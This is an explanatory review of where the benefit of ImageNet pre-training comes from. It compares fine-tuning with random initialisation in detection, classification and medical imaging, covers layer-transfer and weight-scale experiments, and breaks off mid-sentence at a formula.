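# Where the benefit of ImageNet pre-training comes from: early-layer features and learned data statistics

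## What pre-training on ImageNet is and how large its benefit is

Pre-training means training a neural network on one large dataset before training it further on the target task, for which labelled examples are usually scarce. In computer vision, the large dataset has very often been ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs sorted by what they show. For instance, a hospital with a few thousand labelled X-rays may start from a network that can already distinguish dog breeds. Such a network often learns the X-ray task faster than one that starts from random weights, and sometimes performs better once trained.

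It is not obvious why pre-training on ImageNet helps with tasks such as reading X-rays. Knowing what dogs look like doesn't help a network read an X-ray, so whatever carries over must be more general. Proposed explanations range from simple edge detectors to a sensible scale for the numbers in each layer. The size of the benefit is also less settled than one might expect, because it depends heavily on how one runs the comparison.

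### From pixels to class scores

ImageNet is a collection of images organised according to WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) counted 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Pre-training on ImageNet usually means training on a much smaller part of it, the training set of the yearly competition they ran. Since 2012 that set has held 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 photographs per class and one label per photograph. The organisers searched for every class name on several image search engines, in English and in translation, and paid crowd workers to vote on whether each picture showed the named object. When they checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five mistakes. The pictures mostly show objects fairly close up (in the average class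 the object fills 35.8% of the frame), and some distinctions are very fine, such as those between the 120 classes that are dog breeds.

To a network, a photograph is a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. A layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. If $h_0$ stands for the pixels, then layer $l$ computes

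$$h_l = \sigma(W_l h_{l-1} + b_l)$$

and the last layer outputs 1,000 scores, one per class, which a further function turns into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the probability of the correct class rises. One pass through all the training images is an epoch. Early layers are those nearest the image and late layers those nearest the scores. Each number that a layer puts out comes from one unit, and the pattern to which the unit responds is its feature.

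In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the weights of a unit form a small filter, a few pixels wide, which the layer slides across the whole image. The first layer of a CNN trained on photographs tends to learn two kinds of filter, Gabor filters and colour blobs. A Gabor filter is a set of stripes that fades out from its centre, so it responds to an edge or line at one angle. A colour blob responds to a soft patch of one colour against a contrasting one. Later layers combine these responses to detect textures and then larger parts, such as an eye or a wheel.

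A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, which gives a 14 by 14 grid for an ordinary ImageNet picture. At every layer it computes, for each patch, a weighted mixture of the patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. It must learn from data which regions to relate, whereas a CNN is built to combine nearby pixels, so there is reason to suspect that the transformer has more to gain from pre-training.

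### What fine-tuning copies and what it replaces

The last layer of a pre-trained network is of little use on a new task, since its outputs stand for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Fine-tuning therefore replaces it with a randomly initialised layer that has one output per target class, copies all the other weights, and continues training on the target images. Shahriar (2026), in *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, fine-tuned nine small CNNs this way and let all the weights change. A more cautious approach is to freeze all the copied layers and train only the new classifier, or to freeze just the first few. Researchers can also copy some layers and randomise the rest to test which layers the benefit comes from.

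An object detection network must draw a box around every object and name it. Its backbone starts from the pre-trained weights, while the components that propose and label boxes start from random weights.

Besides a set of filters, the copied weights bring a certain scale and, in many networks, stored averages of how strongly each unit responded to ImageNet. Batch normalisation uses these averages to keep the responses in a workable range. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) explains how this affected detectors. Detection uses large images, so only a few fit in memory at once, and averages over so few images are unreliable. A pre-trained detector could avoid the problem by freezing its inherited averages. A randomly initialised detector had no such averages to freeze and trained badly, which researchers could easily mistake for proof that it lacked good features.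 Most of the difficulty went away when He and colleagues switched both kinds of detector to normalisation methods that tolerate small batches.

### Better, or only sooner

The "benefit" of pre-training can mean an accuracy gain, which is better final test performance, or a speed gain, which is less training needed to reach a given performance. If a pre-trained network and a randomly initialised one both train for the same short time, a pure speed gain looks the same as an accuracy gain, because the randomly initialised network would still improve with more training.

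He and colleagues tested this directly on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with about 118,000 training images, 80 categories and about seven labelled objects per image. They trained a standard detector, Mask R-CNN, with backbones of two depths (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, both CNNs) and varied the length of training from 180,000 iterations, the "2×" schedule typical of fine-tuning, to 540,000. They changed only the normalisation and training length, and kept settings that earlier work had tuned for pre-trained networks. The scores below are in average precision (AP), a measure out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places boxes around them more accurately and gives fewer false alarms.

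| Backbone and start | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× | 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random initialisation | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-101, random initialisation | 38.2 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-101, pre-trained | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 42.2 |

Pre-training improves ResNet-50 by 3.5 AP points on the 2× training schedule. By the 6× schedule this gain has disappeared, and the pre-trained model is, if anything, very slightly worse. Pre-training also gave no benefit with a much larger backbone, which reached 50.9 AP from random weights and 50.3 AP from pre-trained ones.

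The randomly initialised detector made about 72 passes over COCO, compared with 24 for ordinary fine-tuning. Kaiming He and colleagues justify the extra passes by noting that the pre-trained detector had already been through 1.28 million ImageNet photographs a hundred times. They estimate that training from scratch catches up after roughly as much computation as pre-training and fine-tuning take together. Pre-training therefore saves time for anyone who downloads the weights for free, but saves little total computation for whoever has to produce them.

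Random initialisation did relatively well on measures that depend on precise location. On a stricter version of AP, which counts a box only if it overlaps the true one closely, it beat pre-training by 1.0 point with ResNet-50 and 0.8 with ResNet-101. For locating the joints of human bodies, the two starting points scored almost the same (65.6 and 65.5), even on the short schedule. He and colleagues attributed this to the pre-training task, because classifying ImageNet photographs teaches a network what is in a picture but very little about exactly where it is.

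### With less target data

In the 2018 experiments, pre-training barely improved final accuracy even when target data was reduced, which is surprising because making up for scarce data is the usual argument for it. With 35,000 COCO images, the pre-trained and randomly initialised detectors both reached 36.3 AP. With 10,000 images, less than a tenth of the full set, the pre-trained detector reached 26.0 AP after 60,000 iterations and the randomly initialised one reached 25.9 after 220,000. In both cases, the researchers searched for the training settings that best suited the pre-trained detector and used them for both, so any bias in the comparison would have favoured pre-training.

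Somewhere below 10,000 training images, the randomly initialised detector no longer matches the pre-trained one. With 3,500 images, the scores were 16.0 with pre-training and 9.3 without. With 1,000, they were 9.9 and 3.5, and tuning the settings separately for random initialisation raised the 3.5 only to 5.4. In the 1,000-image case, the randomly initialised detector fitted its training images as well as the pre-trained one did, though more slowly, but what it learned did not carry over to new images. This suggests that at this size the pre-trained weights hold information about images that the target dataset is too small to supply.

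The number of training images only roughly predicts whether pre-training will help. On PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset, a pre-trained model scored 82.7 with 15,000 training images, while one trained from scratch scored 77.6 and did not improve with longer training. Those images contain an average of 2.3 labelled objects each, in 20 categories, and He and colleagues suspect that having fewer labelled objects and categories has a similar effect to having too few images.

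These results are from 2018 and are for CNNs pre-trained on ImageNet's labels. Later work has supported the main findings but changed some details. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2020) used a stronger backbone and varied the strength of data augmentation, a standard way of stretching a dataset by distorting the training images. On all of COCO, pre-training added 0.3 AP with the mildest augmentation and lowered AP by 1.0 with the strongest. With a fifth of the data, however, it added 2.6 points, from 30.7 to 33.3. A fifth of COCO is around 24,000 images, and based on the earlier experiments, one would have expected training from scratch to match pre-training at that size. It would be unwise to treat the earlier threshold of 10,000 images as fixed, because the two studies differ in backbone, detector and augmentation, and it is hard to say which of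 these moved it.

Zoph and colleagues also trained a detector on COCO, used it to label objects in the same ImageNet photographs, and trained a new detector on both datasets. Under the strongest augmentation, this raised AP by 1.3, whereas pre-training lowered it by 1.0. The photographs evidently contained information useful for COCO that pre-training on class labels did not transfer to the detector.

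*Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2021) found similar evidence with vision transformers. It compared several ways of initialising the network on COCO, with up to 400 epochs of training from random weights and up to 100 for the rest. The larger network reached 49.3 AP after pre-training on ImageNet with labels (supervised pre-training), 50.7 from random weights, and 53.3 after pre-training on the same photographs without labels by masked autoencoding, in which the network fills in hidden patches of the picture. Every kind of pre-training shortened training about fourfold. The parity that He and colleagues found therefore seems to be due to the classification task as much as to the photographs, and the statement "ImageNet pre-training does not improve detection" needs the word "supervised".

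### Classification, and how the gain fades

Detection is arguably a hard case for ImageNet weights because they were trained for classification, a different task. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested transfer to other classification datasets, where one would expect more to carry over. It used 16 CNNs and 12 datasets of 2,040 to 75,750 training images, covering subjects such as foods, birds, cars, aircraft, textures and scenes. The study trained each network on each dataset in three ways: with all its ImageNet layers frozen and a new classifier on top, by fine-tuning, and from random initialisation.

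Fine-tuning a pre-trained network beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 pairings of network and dataset. On two datasets, though, the margin was small. The best network scored 93.3% on Stanford Cars after fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch. On FGVC Aircraft, a set of 100 aircraft types with only 6,667 training images, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%.

Pre-training helped little on Stanford Cars, even though ImageNet contains 12,455 images of cars, more than the 8,144 in the Stanford training set. This is probably because ImageNet sorts its cars into only ten broad classes, such as "sports car", so the network never had to learn to tell similar cars apart. Stanford Cars has 196 classes, defined by make, model and year. Pre-training kept its advantage on Oxford-IIIT Pets, another fine-grained dataset, where most of the cat and dog breeds are also ImageNet classes.

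The gain also shrank as the number of target images grew. On Aircraft, training from scratch matched pre-training with only 1,600 images, 16 per class. With 47 to 800 images in total, a simple classifier on frozen ImageNet layers did at least as well as fine-tuning. Frozen layers are not trained further, so if they help, it must be because their existing responses are informative about the new images, not because they speed up training.

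Pre-training sped up training even where its accuracy gain did not hold up. Kornblith and colleagues measured how long one network took to reach 90% of its best odds of a correct answer. Averaged over the datasets, fine-tuning needed 26 epochs and training from scratch needed 444, a 17-fold difference. Zoph and colleagues found speed-ups between 1.3-fold and 8-fold on COCO. The speed-up varies a great deal with the task and the training recipe, but it did not disappear in any of these studies.

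The paper's best-known claim, that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also transfer better (a correlation of 0.96 after fine-tuning), has turned out to apply less broadly than it first appeared. All 12 datasets came from the web, like ImageNet. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) made the same comparison with 19 networks on six datasets that specialists had collected for practical purposes, such as retinal photographs, satellite images and wildlife camera pictures. On four of the six, among networks already above 70% on ImageNet, ten more points of ImageNet accuracy were associated with a gain of half a point or less on the target dataset. This finding is about which pre-trained network to choose, not whether pre-training beats a random start.

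The newer evidence on that second question is mixed, and most of it comes with a complication. *Fine-Grained Image Recognition from Scratch with Teacher-Guided Data Augmentation* (Rios, Mikael and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.2% on FGVC Aircraft for a randomly initialised ResNet-34, against 89.5% for an ordinary fine-tuned one. However, the randomly initialised network learned partly by imitating a larger teacher network that the team had already fine-tuned, so it may have indirectly gained some of what the teacher learned from ImageNet.

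Shahriar's 2026 results suggest the opposite. EfficientNet-B0, a small CNN, was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 (ten everyday classes, 45,000 training images) for at most 20 epochs and scored 5.38 percentage points below its pre-trained counterpart. In a separate run on a 100-epoch schedule, the gap was 3.29 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap fell from 14.90 points to 10.10. Longer training narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with far more images than the 1,600 that had been enough for aircraft. Part of the remaining gap may be a real benefit of pre-training, since ImageNet covers many of the same everyday things. Part may come from the baseline, because Shahriar used one common recipe without tuning it for random initialization, and ran each setting once.

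The benefit also seems to depend on network size. In *Infrared Object Detection with Ultra Small ConvNets* (2025), ImageNet weights clearly helped large networks and some mid-sized ones on infrared images, while random initialisation became competitive in the very smallest. The paper's explanation is that a tiny network runs out of capacity before its initial weights make much difference.

### Comparing networks from the inside

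*Understanding the Effects of Pre-Training for Object Detectors via Eigenspectrum* (2019) followed up the COCO result and found that detectors pre-trained on ImageNet behave differently from those trained from random initialization, even when their accuracy is about the same.

To say how different two networks are, researchers compare the responses of their layers to the same $n$ images. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of these responses, with one row per image and one column per unit, each column shifted to average zero. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and one of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible, then for further such pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Its weakness is that once both layers have at least as many independent units as there are images, it returns a perfect match whatever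 the networks have learned. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks instead whether the two layers agree about which images resemble each other. In its usual linear form it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, tried both on ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and checked how often a layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. CKA got this right 99.3% of the time and the best variant of CCA 15.1%. CKA has remained among the most widely used measures, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*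 (2025). The 2019 experiments also found that networks trained on two different datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, had similar early layers and dissimilar late ones. That fits the idea that early features are general, though a feature can be common to many networks without being what makes pre-training useful.

### Four candidate explanations

Early-layer features are the most familiar candidate for the source of the benefit. Edges and patches of colour occur in nearly every kind of image, so a network that starts with Gabor filters and colour blobs does not have to learn them from scarce target data. He et al. assume something similar when they write that a randomly initialised detector must first learn the edges and textures that pre-training supplies, but they did not test this. If this is right, copying only the first few layers should give nearly all of the benefit.

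Features at every depth may contribute, including late ones that respond to fur or wheels. If so, the gain should keep growing as researchers copy more layers, and it should be larger when the target images resemble the source images. This explanation and the previous one are both forms of feature reuse, the view that pre-training helps because the features a network learns from ImageNet are also useful on other datasets.

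Weight statistics would be a much less interesting explanation for the benefit. Signals that pass through dozens of layers can grow or vanish if the weights have the wrong scale, and pre-trained weights necessarily have a scale at which the network trains. Statistics-matched initialisation draws random weights with the mean and variance of each pre-trained layer but keeps none of its learned filters. If it gave the full benefit of pre-training, that would favour this explanation.

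Data statistics are regularities in images that a network can learn without recognising what the images show, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar colours. They would be the likely source of the benefit if pre-training still helped when the pre-training images contained no recognisable objects or had meaningless labels.

The candidate explanations overlap more than this division suggests. A Gabor filter is a learned feature, but it also reflects how neighbouring pixels vary together in photographs, so evidence for early-layer features can also be evidence for learned data statistics. The accuracy gain and the speed gain may also have different causes. A well-chosen scale of weights could plausibly explain why a pre-trained detector is more accurate early in training on 118,000 COCO images. It does not explain well why, with 1,000 images, the randomly initialised detector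 fitted its training set just as well as the pre-trained one but did far worse on new images.

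## Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) ran an influential early test of the early-layer explanation in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They trained a network on half of ImageNet's classes, copied some of its layers into a new network, and trained the new network on the other half.

A network's first layer learns Gabor filters and colour blobs whatever photographs it is trained on, while its last layer is specific to the classes it was trained to predict, so features must change from general to specific somewhere in between. Yosinski and colleagues call features learned on task A general with respect to task B to the extent that they also work for B. For example, a unit that responds to fur may be general between dogs and cats but of little use for telling lorries apart.

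### Two sets of classes and four kinds of network

The researchers divided the 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each. This makes the two sets similar. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, for example, and each set gets six or seven, so a network trained on either set learns something about cats.

The network had eight layers and closely followed AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Its first five layers were convolutional and its last three were fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. Training one network took about nine and a half days on a single graphics processor, so the study has few runs for each setting.

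The team first trained a base network on each set, baseA and baseB. They then copied the first *n* layers of a base network into a new one, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the result. They did this for every *n* from 1 to 7 and in both directions, but it is enough to follow the networks whose target is B. With *n* = 3, there are four of them:

| Network | Source of layers 1–3 | Layers 4–8 | Layers 1–3 while training on B |
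|---|---|---|---|
| B3B | baseB | random | frozen |
| A3B | baseA | random | frozen |
| B3B+ | baseB | random | fine-tuned |
| A3B+ | baseA | random | fine-tuned |

B3B is the control needed to interpret the other results. It copies the first three layers from a network trained on B, freezes them, and trains the layers above them on B again. Because the frozen features were learned on B, a mismatch between features and data cannot explain a score below baseB. The loss must come from cutting the network after layer 3 and retraining the upper part on top of a fixed lower part.

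A3B has the same cut and the same frozen layers, and differs from B3B only in the classes from which the copied features came. Its shortfall from baseB therefore splits into two parts, which hold for any *n*:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(\text{baseB})-\mathrm{acc}(AnB)}_{\text{total loss}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(\text{baseB})-\mathrm{acc}(BnB)}_{\text{loss from the cut}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(BnB)-\mathrm{acc}(AnB)}_{\text{loss from specific features}}$$

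Comparing the two fine-tuned networks, A3B+ and B3B+, measures the gain from pre-training. A3B+ might beat baseB only because it has had twice as much training, once on A and once on B. B3B+ has had the same amount of training as A3B+, but all on B, so if A3B+ beats B3B+, the advantage comes from having learned from A.

### What freezing costs at each depth

BaseB correctly classified 62.5% of the validation images for its 500 classes. A new network with layer 1, layer 2 or both copied from A and frozen did about as well. The second layer's features were thus as general as the Gabor filters and colour blobs in the first, at least between these two sets of classes.

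Accuracy fell slightly when the copied layers included layer 3, and more clearly when they extended to layers 4 through 7. With seven layers copied, only the final classifier was trained, and accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points. The network still reached roughly 54% using features learned entirely from other classes.

More surprisingly, the self-copied networks did worse than baseB when three to six layers were copied, especially with four or five. They lost nothing with one or two layers copied, and almost nothing with seven. BaseB's own upper layers would have fitted the frozen lower ones exactly, so a solution with 62.5% accuracy existed in every case, but training did not always find it.

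Yosinski and colleagues call the cause fragile co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers that are trained together develop features that interact in complicated ways, and the upper layers cannot relearn these interactions while the lower ones stay fixed. Near the top of the network, only one or two layers have to be relearned, which seems to be easy enough.

Without subtracting this loss, which the self-copied control measures, the middle layers would look much more specialised than they are. In the A-to-B networks, most of the loss at layers 3, 4 and 5 comes from breaking up co-adapted layers, while most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 comes from features specific to the classes in A.

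Co-adapted layers may not need the particular layers they were trained with. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) joined the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of AlexNet through a single small trainable layer, a method now known as stitching. AlexNet's error on ImageNet was 43% on its own and 46% when its first four layers came from a different network trained on ImageNet. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that more modern CNNs trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights could be stitched at any layer with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error.

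So layers that never trained together can work together after a simple linear adjustment. The mid-network loss therefore probably comes mostly from the difficulty of training several new layers on top of fixed ones, and less from a fundamental property of the features. Yosinski and colleagues also describe it as an optimisation problem, so the two accounts differ in emphasis more than they contradict each other.

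The difficulty persists in newer designs. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) tested ConvNeXt, a CNN that splits convolution into two steps. Depthwise filters detect spatial patterns within one channel (the output of one unit across the image), and pointwise layers then mix the channels at each position. When the team copied a small ConvNeXt's own pointwise layers back into it and froze them, accuracy fell on five of six datasets, including a drop from 87.6% to 63.6% on food photographs.

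### Man-made and natural classes

A random split makes the two sets about as similar as they can be. To make them as different as ImageNet allows, Yosinski and colleagues put man-made things in one set and natural things in the other. They sorted most classes using WordNet's hierarchy, which places 522 under "artifact" and 410 under "organism". They assigned the other 68 by hand, counting pizza and bagels as man-made and bananas and volcanoes as natural. This gave 551 man-made and 449 natural classes.

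With seven frozen layers, the loss was 25 points, compared with 8 for the random split. The gap between the two splits widened as more layers were copied, which supports the idea that later features depend more on what the source photographs show. This is the experiment's main evidence on domain distance, but it covers a rather narrow range, because a bagel and a banana are both everyday objects in colour photographs from the web.

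The stitching experiments showed a similar pattern when the two networks' training tasks differed somewhat more. When AlexNet's lower layers came from a network trained to recognise scenes instead of objects, its error was 43% with one such layer, 47% with two, 54% with four and 65% with five.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to later networks. Babaiee and colleagues repeated the man-made and natural split with ResNet-50, and the network kept 92.5% of its accuracy with all 49 copied convolutional layers frozen. Smaller ResNets kept much less, closer to the 2014 network. Deeper and more accurate networks therefore showed less specialisation, the opposite of what one would expect if it were simply what happens in late layers. In ConvNeXt, copying every depthwise filter did not reduce accuracy, which was 86.9% with or without the copied filters.

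The ConvNeXt result is weaker evidence for general late features than it appears, because the pointwise layers could still learn. The network performed just as well when the team repeated the filters from its first three layers throughout the network, so most of its ability probably comes from the pointwise layers, which combine the filters' outputs.

Training data seem to matter at least as much as depth. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or 100 ImageNet classes. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on each layer's outputs, using datasets the network had not been trained on. In 39 of the 64 networks, the last layer before the output gave less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy. More training classes, larger images and data augmentation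 all reduced this drop in accuracy. Widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes did not show the drop, except for ResNet-50.

Vision transformers can show the same pattern. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) tested a transformer pre-trained on the larger ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes. Its last layers worked well on flower images, but its middle layers worked better on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. After fine-tuning on the target images, the last layers were best on every dataset. The researchers had no independent measure of domain distance and ranked the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, so the ranking may partly reflect how hard each dataset is rather than how far it is from ImageNet.

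Together, these results support a weaker claim than the usual summary of the 2014 paper. Late features can be specific to the source classes, and the effect tends to grow as the source and target domains become less similar, but its strength depends on the network and on how varied its training data were.

### Random filters in place of learned ones

If the upper layers could learn to compensate for any early filters, good results with frozen early layers would be little evidence that the learned filters were useful. This was a reasonable concern in 2014, because an earlier study had found that random filters worked almost as well as learned ones in small networks on a small dataset.

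Yosinski and colleagues therefore froze random weights in the first *n* layers and trained the rest. Accuracy dropped quickly with one and then two random layers, and was close to chance with three or more. Features copied from man-made to natural classes, or the reverse, did better than random ones at every depth. So the copied features were useful even between dissimilar classes, and the upper layers could not have done as well with arbitrary features.

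The collapse at three layers is harder to interpret. Training failed to converge, and the researchers note that other settings might have worked much better. Random weights also differ from copied ones in both scale and filters, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of reusing features from the effect of weight statistics.

Later work shows that the collapse depends on the architecture. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze all spatial filters in several CNNs at random values and trained only the pointwise layers and other components on ImageNet. Most networks scored 3.21 to 8.19 points below the same networks with learned filters. ResNet-18, which has no pointwise layers after its spatial ones, scored 35.34 points below.

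The explanation is simple algebra. If a pointwise layer directly follows a spatial one, its output is a weighted sum of the spatial filters' outputs, which equals the output of one new filter:

$$\sum_j w_j\,(F_j * x) = \Big(\sum_j w_j F_j\Big) * x$$

Here $x$ is the input, $F_j$ are the random filters, $w_j$ are the learned weights and $*$ is convolution. With enough random filters, the network can build almost any filter it needs. (In practice a nonlinear function usually sits between the two steps, so the equality is only approximate.) The 2014 network had no such layers, so it could use only its fixed random filters.

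### General features and the source of the gain

All the results so far are about how much accuracy a network loses when its copied layers cannot change. The benefit of pre-training appears when they can. Fine-tuning removed the loss from broken co-adaptation, and networks with layers from A then did better on B than baseB did. Yosinski and colleagues averaged these gains over ranges of *n*, because they had so few runs at each depth:

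| Number of layers copied | Gain over baseB (points) | Gain over self-copied, fine-tuned networks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 to 7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 to 7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The right-hand column shows that longer training explains only 0.2 to 0.4 points of the gain. The rest comes from A, and it remained after 450,000 further training steps on a target set of 645,000 photographs. A plausible explanation is that even this many photographs were not enough for the network. In a separate test with all 1,000 classes and a shorter training schedule, cutting the photographs per class from 1,300 to 750 lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 51.5%.

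When the team copied layers 1 and 2 from A and froze them, the network matched baseB but did not beat it, so the copied features were no better than the ones baseB had learned for itself. General features are interchangeable between datasets, and copying them brings no gain if the target dataset is large enough to learn them from. The perfect transfer of the early layers therefore does not show that the gain in the other set of results comes from them.

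The gain over baseB grew as more layers were copied, whereas the early-layer explanation predicts that one or two layers should give nearly all of it. Assuming each depth counts equally in the averages, the gain was about 1.1 points from copying one or two layers, 1.4 from three or four, and 2.1 from five to seven. The later layers, which were the least general when frozen, still added something once they could adapt.

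This trend is small, however, and much less clear in the other column. Compared with the self-copied networks, the same calculation gives a gain of about 1.4 points for one or two layers, 1.0 for three or four, and 1.7 for five to seven. Rounding alone could change some of these figures by 0.3. The safest conclusion is that copying any number of layers helped and copying most of them helped slightly more.

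Even that may not hold for newer networks. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that in modern residual networks (which have shortcut connections between layers), transferring every possible layer often gave lower accuracy than giving the last few blocks new random weights, and that the best learning rate changed with the number of layers reset. Yosinski and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, so part of any difference between depths could arise because those settings suited some depths better than others.

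The gain from fine-tuning was also measured in only one eight-layer network, with ImageNet photographs as both source and target, and on the random split, where the two sets of classes were similar. That similarity made the later layers' features especially likely to be useful. On X-rays or retinal scans, dog and car features should matter less, and the early layers might account for a larger share of any remaining gain. Later researchers tested this by copying only part of a pre-trained network into medical models.

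## Retinal photographs and chest X-rays: keeping only the scale of the weights

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, tried partial copying on medical images. They also tested keeping the scale of the pre-trained weights but not the features. ImageNet weights made training much faster but hardly more accurate, and a good part of the extra speed remained when only the scale was kept.

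### Two diagnostic tasks and six networks

One task uses about 250,000 retinal photographs to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes. Doctors grade the disease on a five-point scale, and the networks had to identify eyes with damage severe enough to need a specialist. The other task uses CheXpert, a public collection of about 223,000 chest X-rays, to detect five conditions, including fluid in the lungs (oedema) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly).

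In each task, the same organ fills every image, and the signs of disease are small changes in texture, such as tiny red dots on the retina or a cloudy white patch in a lung.

The metric for both tasks is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to one without it, so guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

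Raghu and colleagues tested two standard CNNs, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and four much smaller ones they designed, called CBR networks. A CBR network consists of four or five rounds of convolution, batch normalisation and setting negative values to zero. The CBR networks are less accurate on ImageNet, with the right class among their top five predictions for 68% to 78% of photographs, compared with 92% to 94% for the standard networks. On the retinal task, they were nearly as accurate. The AUCs below are averages of three runs.

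| Network | Weights (millions) | Random initialisation (%) | Pre-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 |

The largest gain from pre-training is 0.3 points, for ResNet-50. The three runs differed from one another by much less than that, so the gain is probably real, but it is very small for a technique that nearly everyone in medical imaging was using.

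The chest X-ray results are less consistent. Averaged over the five conditions, ResNet-50 scored 83.5% from random weights and 83.2% from pre-trained ones. Three of the four small networks gained from pre-training, by averages of 0.7, 1.2 and 1.8 points. Much of this gain was on oedema, where CBR-Tiny rose from 84.9% to 89.8%. Raghu and colleagues call the gains mixed, which is fair because repeated runs of the same network often differed by a point or more. Even so, the X-ray results support the claim that pre-training does not help less strongly than the retinal results do.

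### Large networks that hardly change

Pre-training had a lasting effect on how the large networks worked, even though it barely changed their scores. Raghu and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare the responses of the top two layers in differently initialised networks. Two ResNet-50s trained from different random weights resembled each other more than either resembled a pre-trained one. The difference was less clear in the small networks.

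They then measured how similar each layer was before and after medical training. If a layer starts with ImageNet weights and barely changes, this could mean that its features were useful for the medical task, but a layer might also change little from random weights. They therefore made the same comparison for networks with random starting weights. The lowest layers changed least in every network, but similarity to the starting point was clearly higher in the pre-trained networks only for the lowest two or so layers. This is their first piece of evidence that feature reuse happens mostly in the early layers.

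However, the first layer of ResNet-50 also stayed close to its starting point when that starting point was random, and random weights contain no features to reuse. The researchers compared the first layers of two kinds of ResNet-50 pairs, those with two random starts and those with one random and one pre-trained start. Similarity before training accounted for 75% of the variation in similarity after training for one kind of pair and 84% for the other. They found no such pattern in CBR-Small or in ResNet-50's higher layers.

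ResNet-50's first-layer filters changed little during training, whether they started as Gabor filters or as noise. CBR-Small's filters changed a lot. The network learned no Gabor filters when it started from random weights, and it erased some of them when it started from ImageNet weights. The retinal task therefore did not require Gabor filters, the standard example of a general feature, at least in this small network.

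Raghu and colleagues take another comparison in the paper as a sign that pre-training mainly affects the low layers, but the comparison lacks a good control. Two ResNet-50s fine-tuned from ImageNet weights had a first-layer similarity of 0.865, compared with 0.647 for two trained from random weights, and this gap shrank to 0.037 in the last block. The pre-trained pair started from identical weights and the random pair from different ones, so any layer that hardly changes during training will produce a gap, whatever its weights contain. Two runs from the same random weights would have been a better control.

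### Copying weights up to a chosen depth

A more direct test is to copy only some of the pre-trained weights. ResNet-50 has one convolutional layer at the bottom, then four blocks of many layers each. Raghu and colleagues, who call this method weight transfusion, copied the first layer only, then the first layer and block 1, and so on up to the whole network. Each time, they gave the remaining layers random weights, trained every layer on the retinal images, and counted the steps until the network reached 91% AUC. Because the copied layers were trained too, the test measures how good a starting point the weights provide, not how well they work unchanged.

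Copying the first layer reduced the number of training steps more than adding any later block did, even though each block contains far more layers. The first layer has 64 filters of seven by seven pixels in three colours, or 9,408 weights, about 0.04% of the network. The pattern was broadly the same in CBR-LargeW, although its higher layers mattered slightly more.

The researchers then asked whether the first layer's weights had to be learned at all. They generated Gabor filters from a formula, which up to a constant factor is

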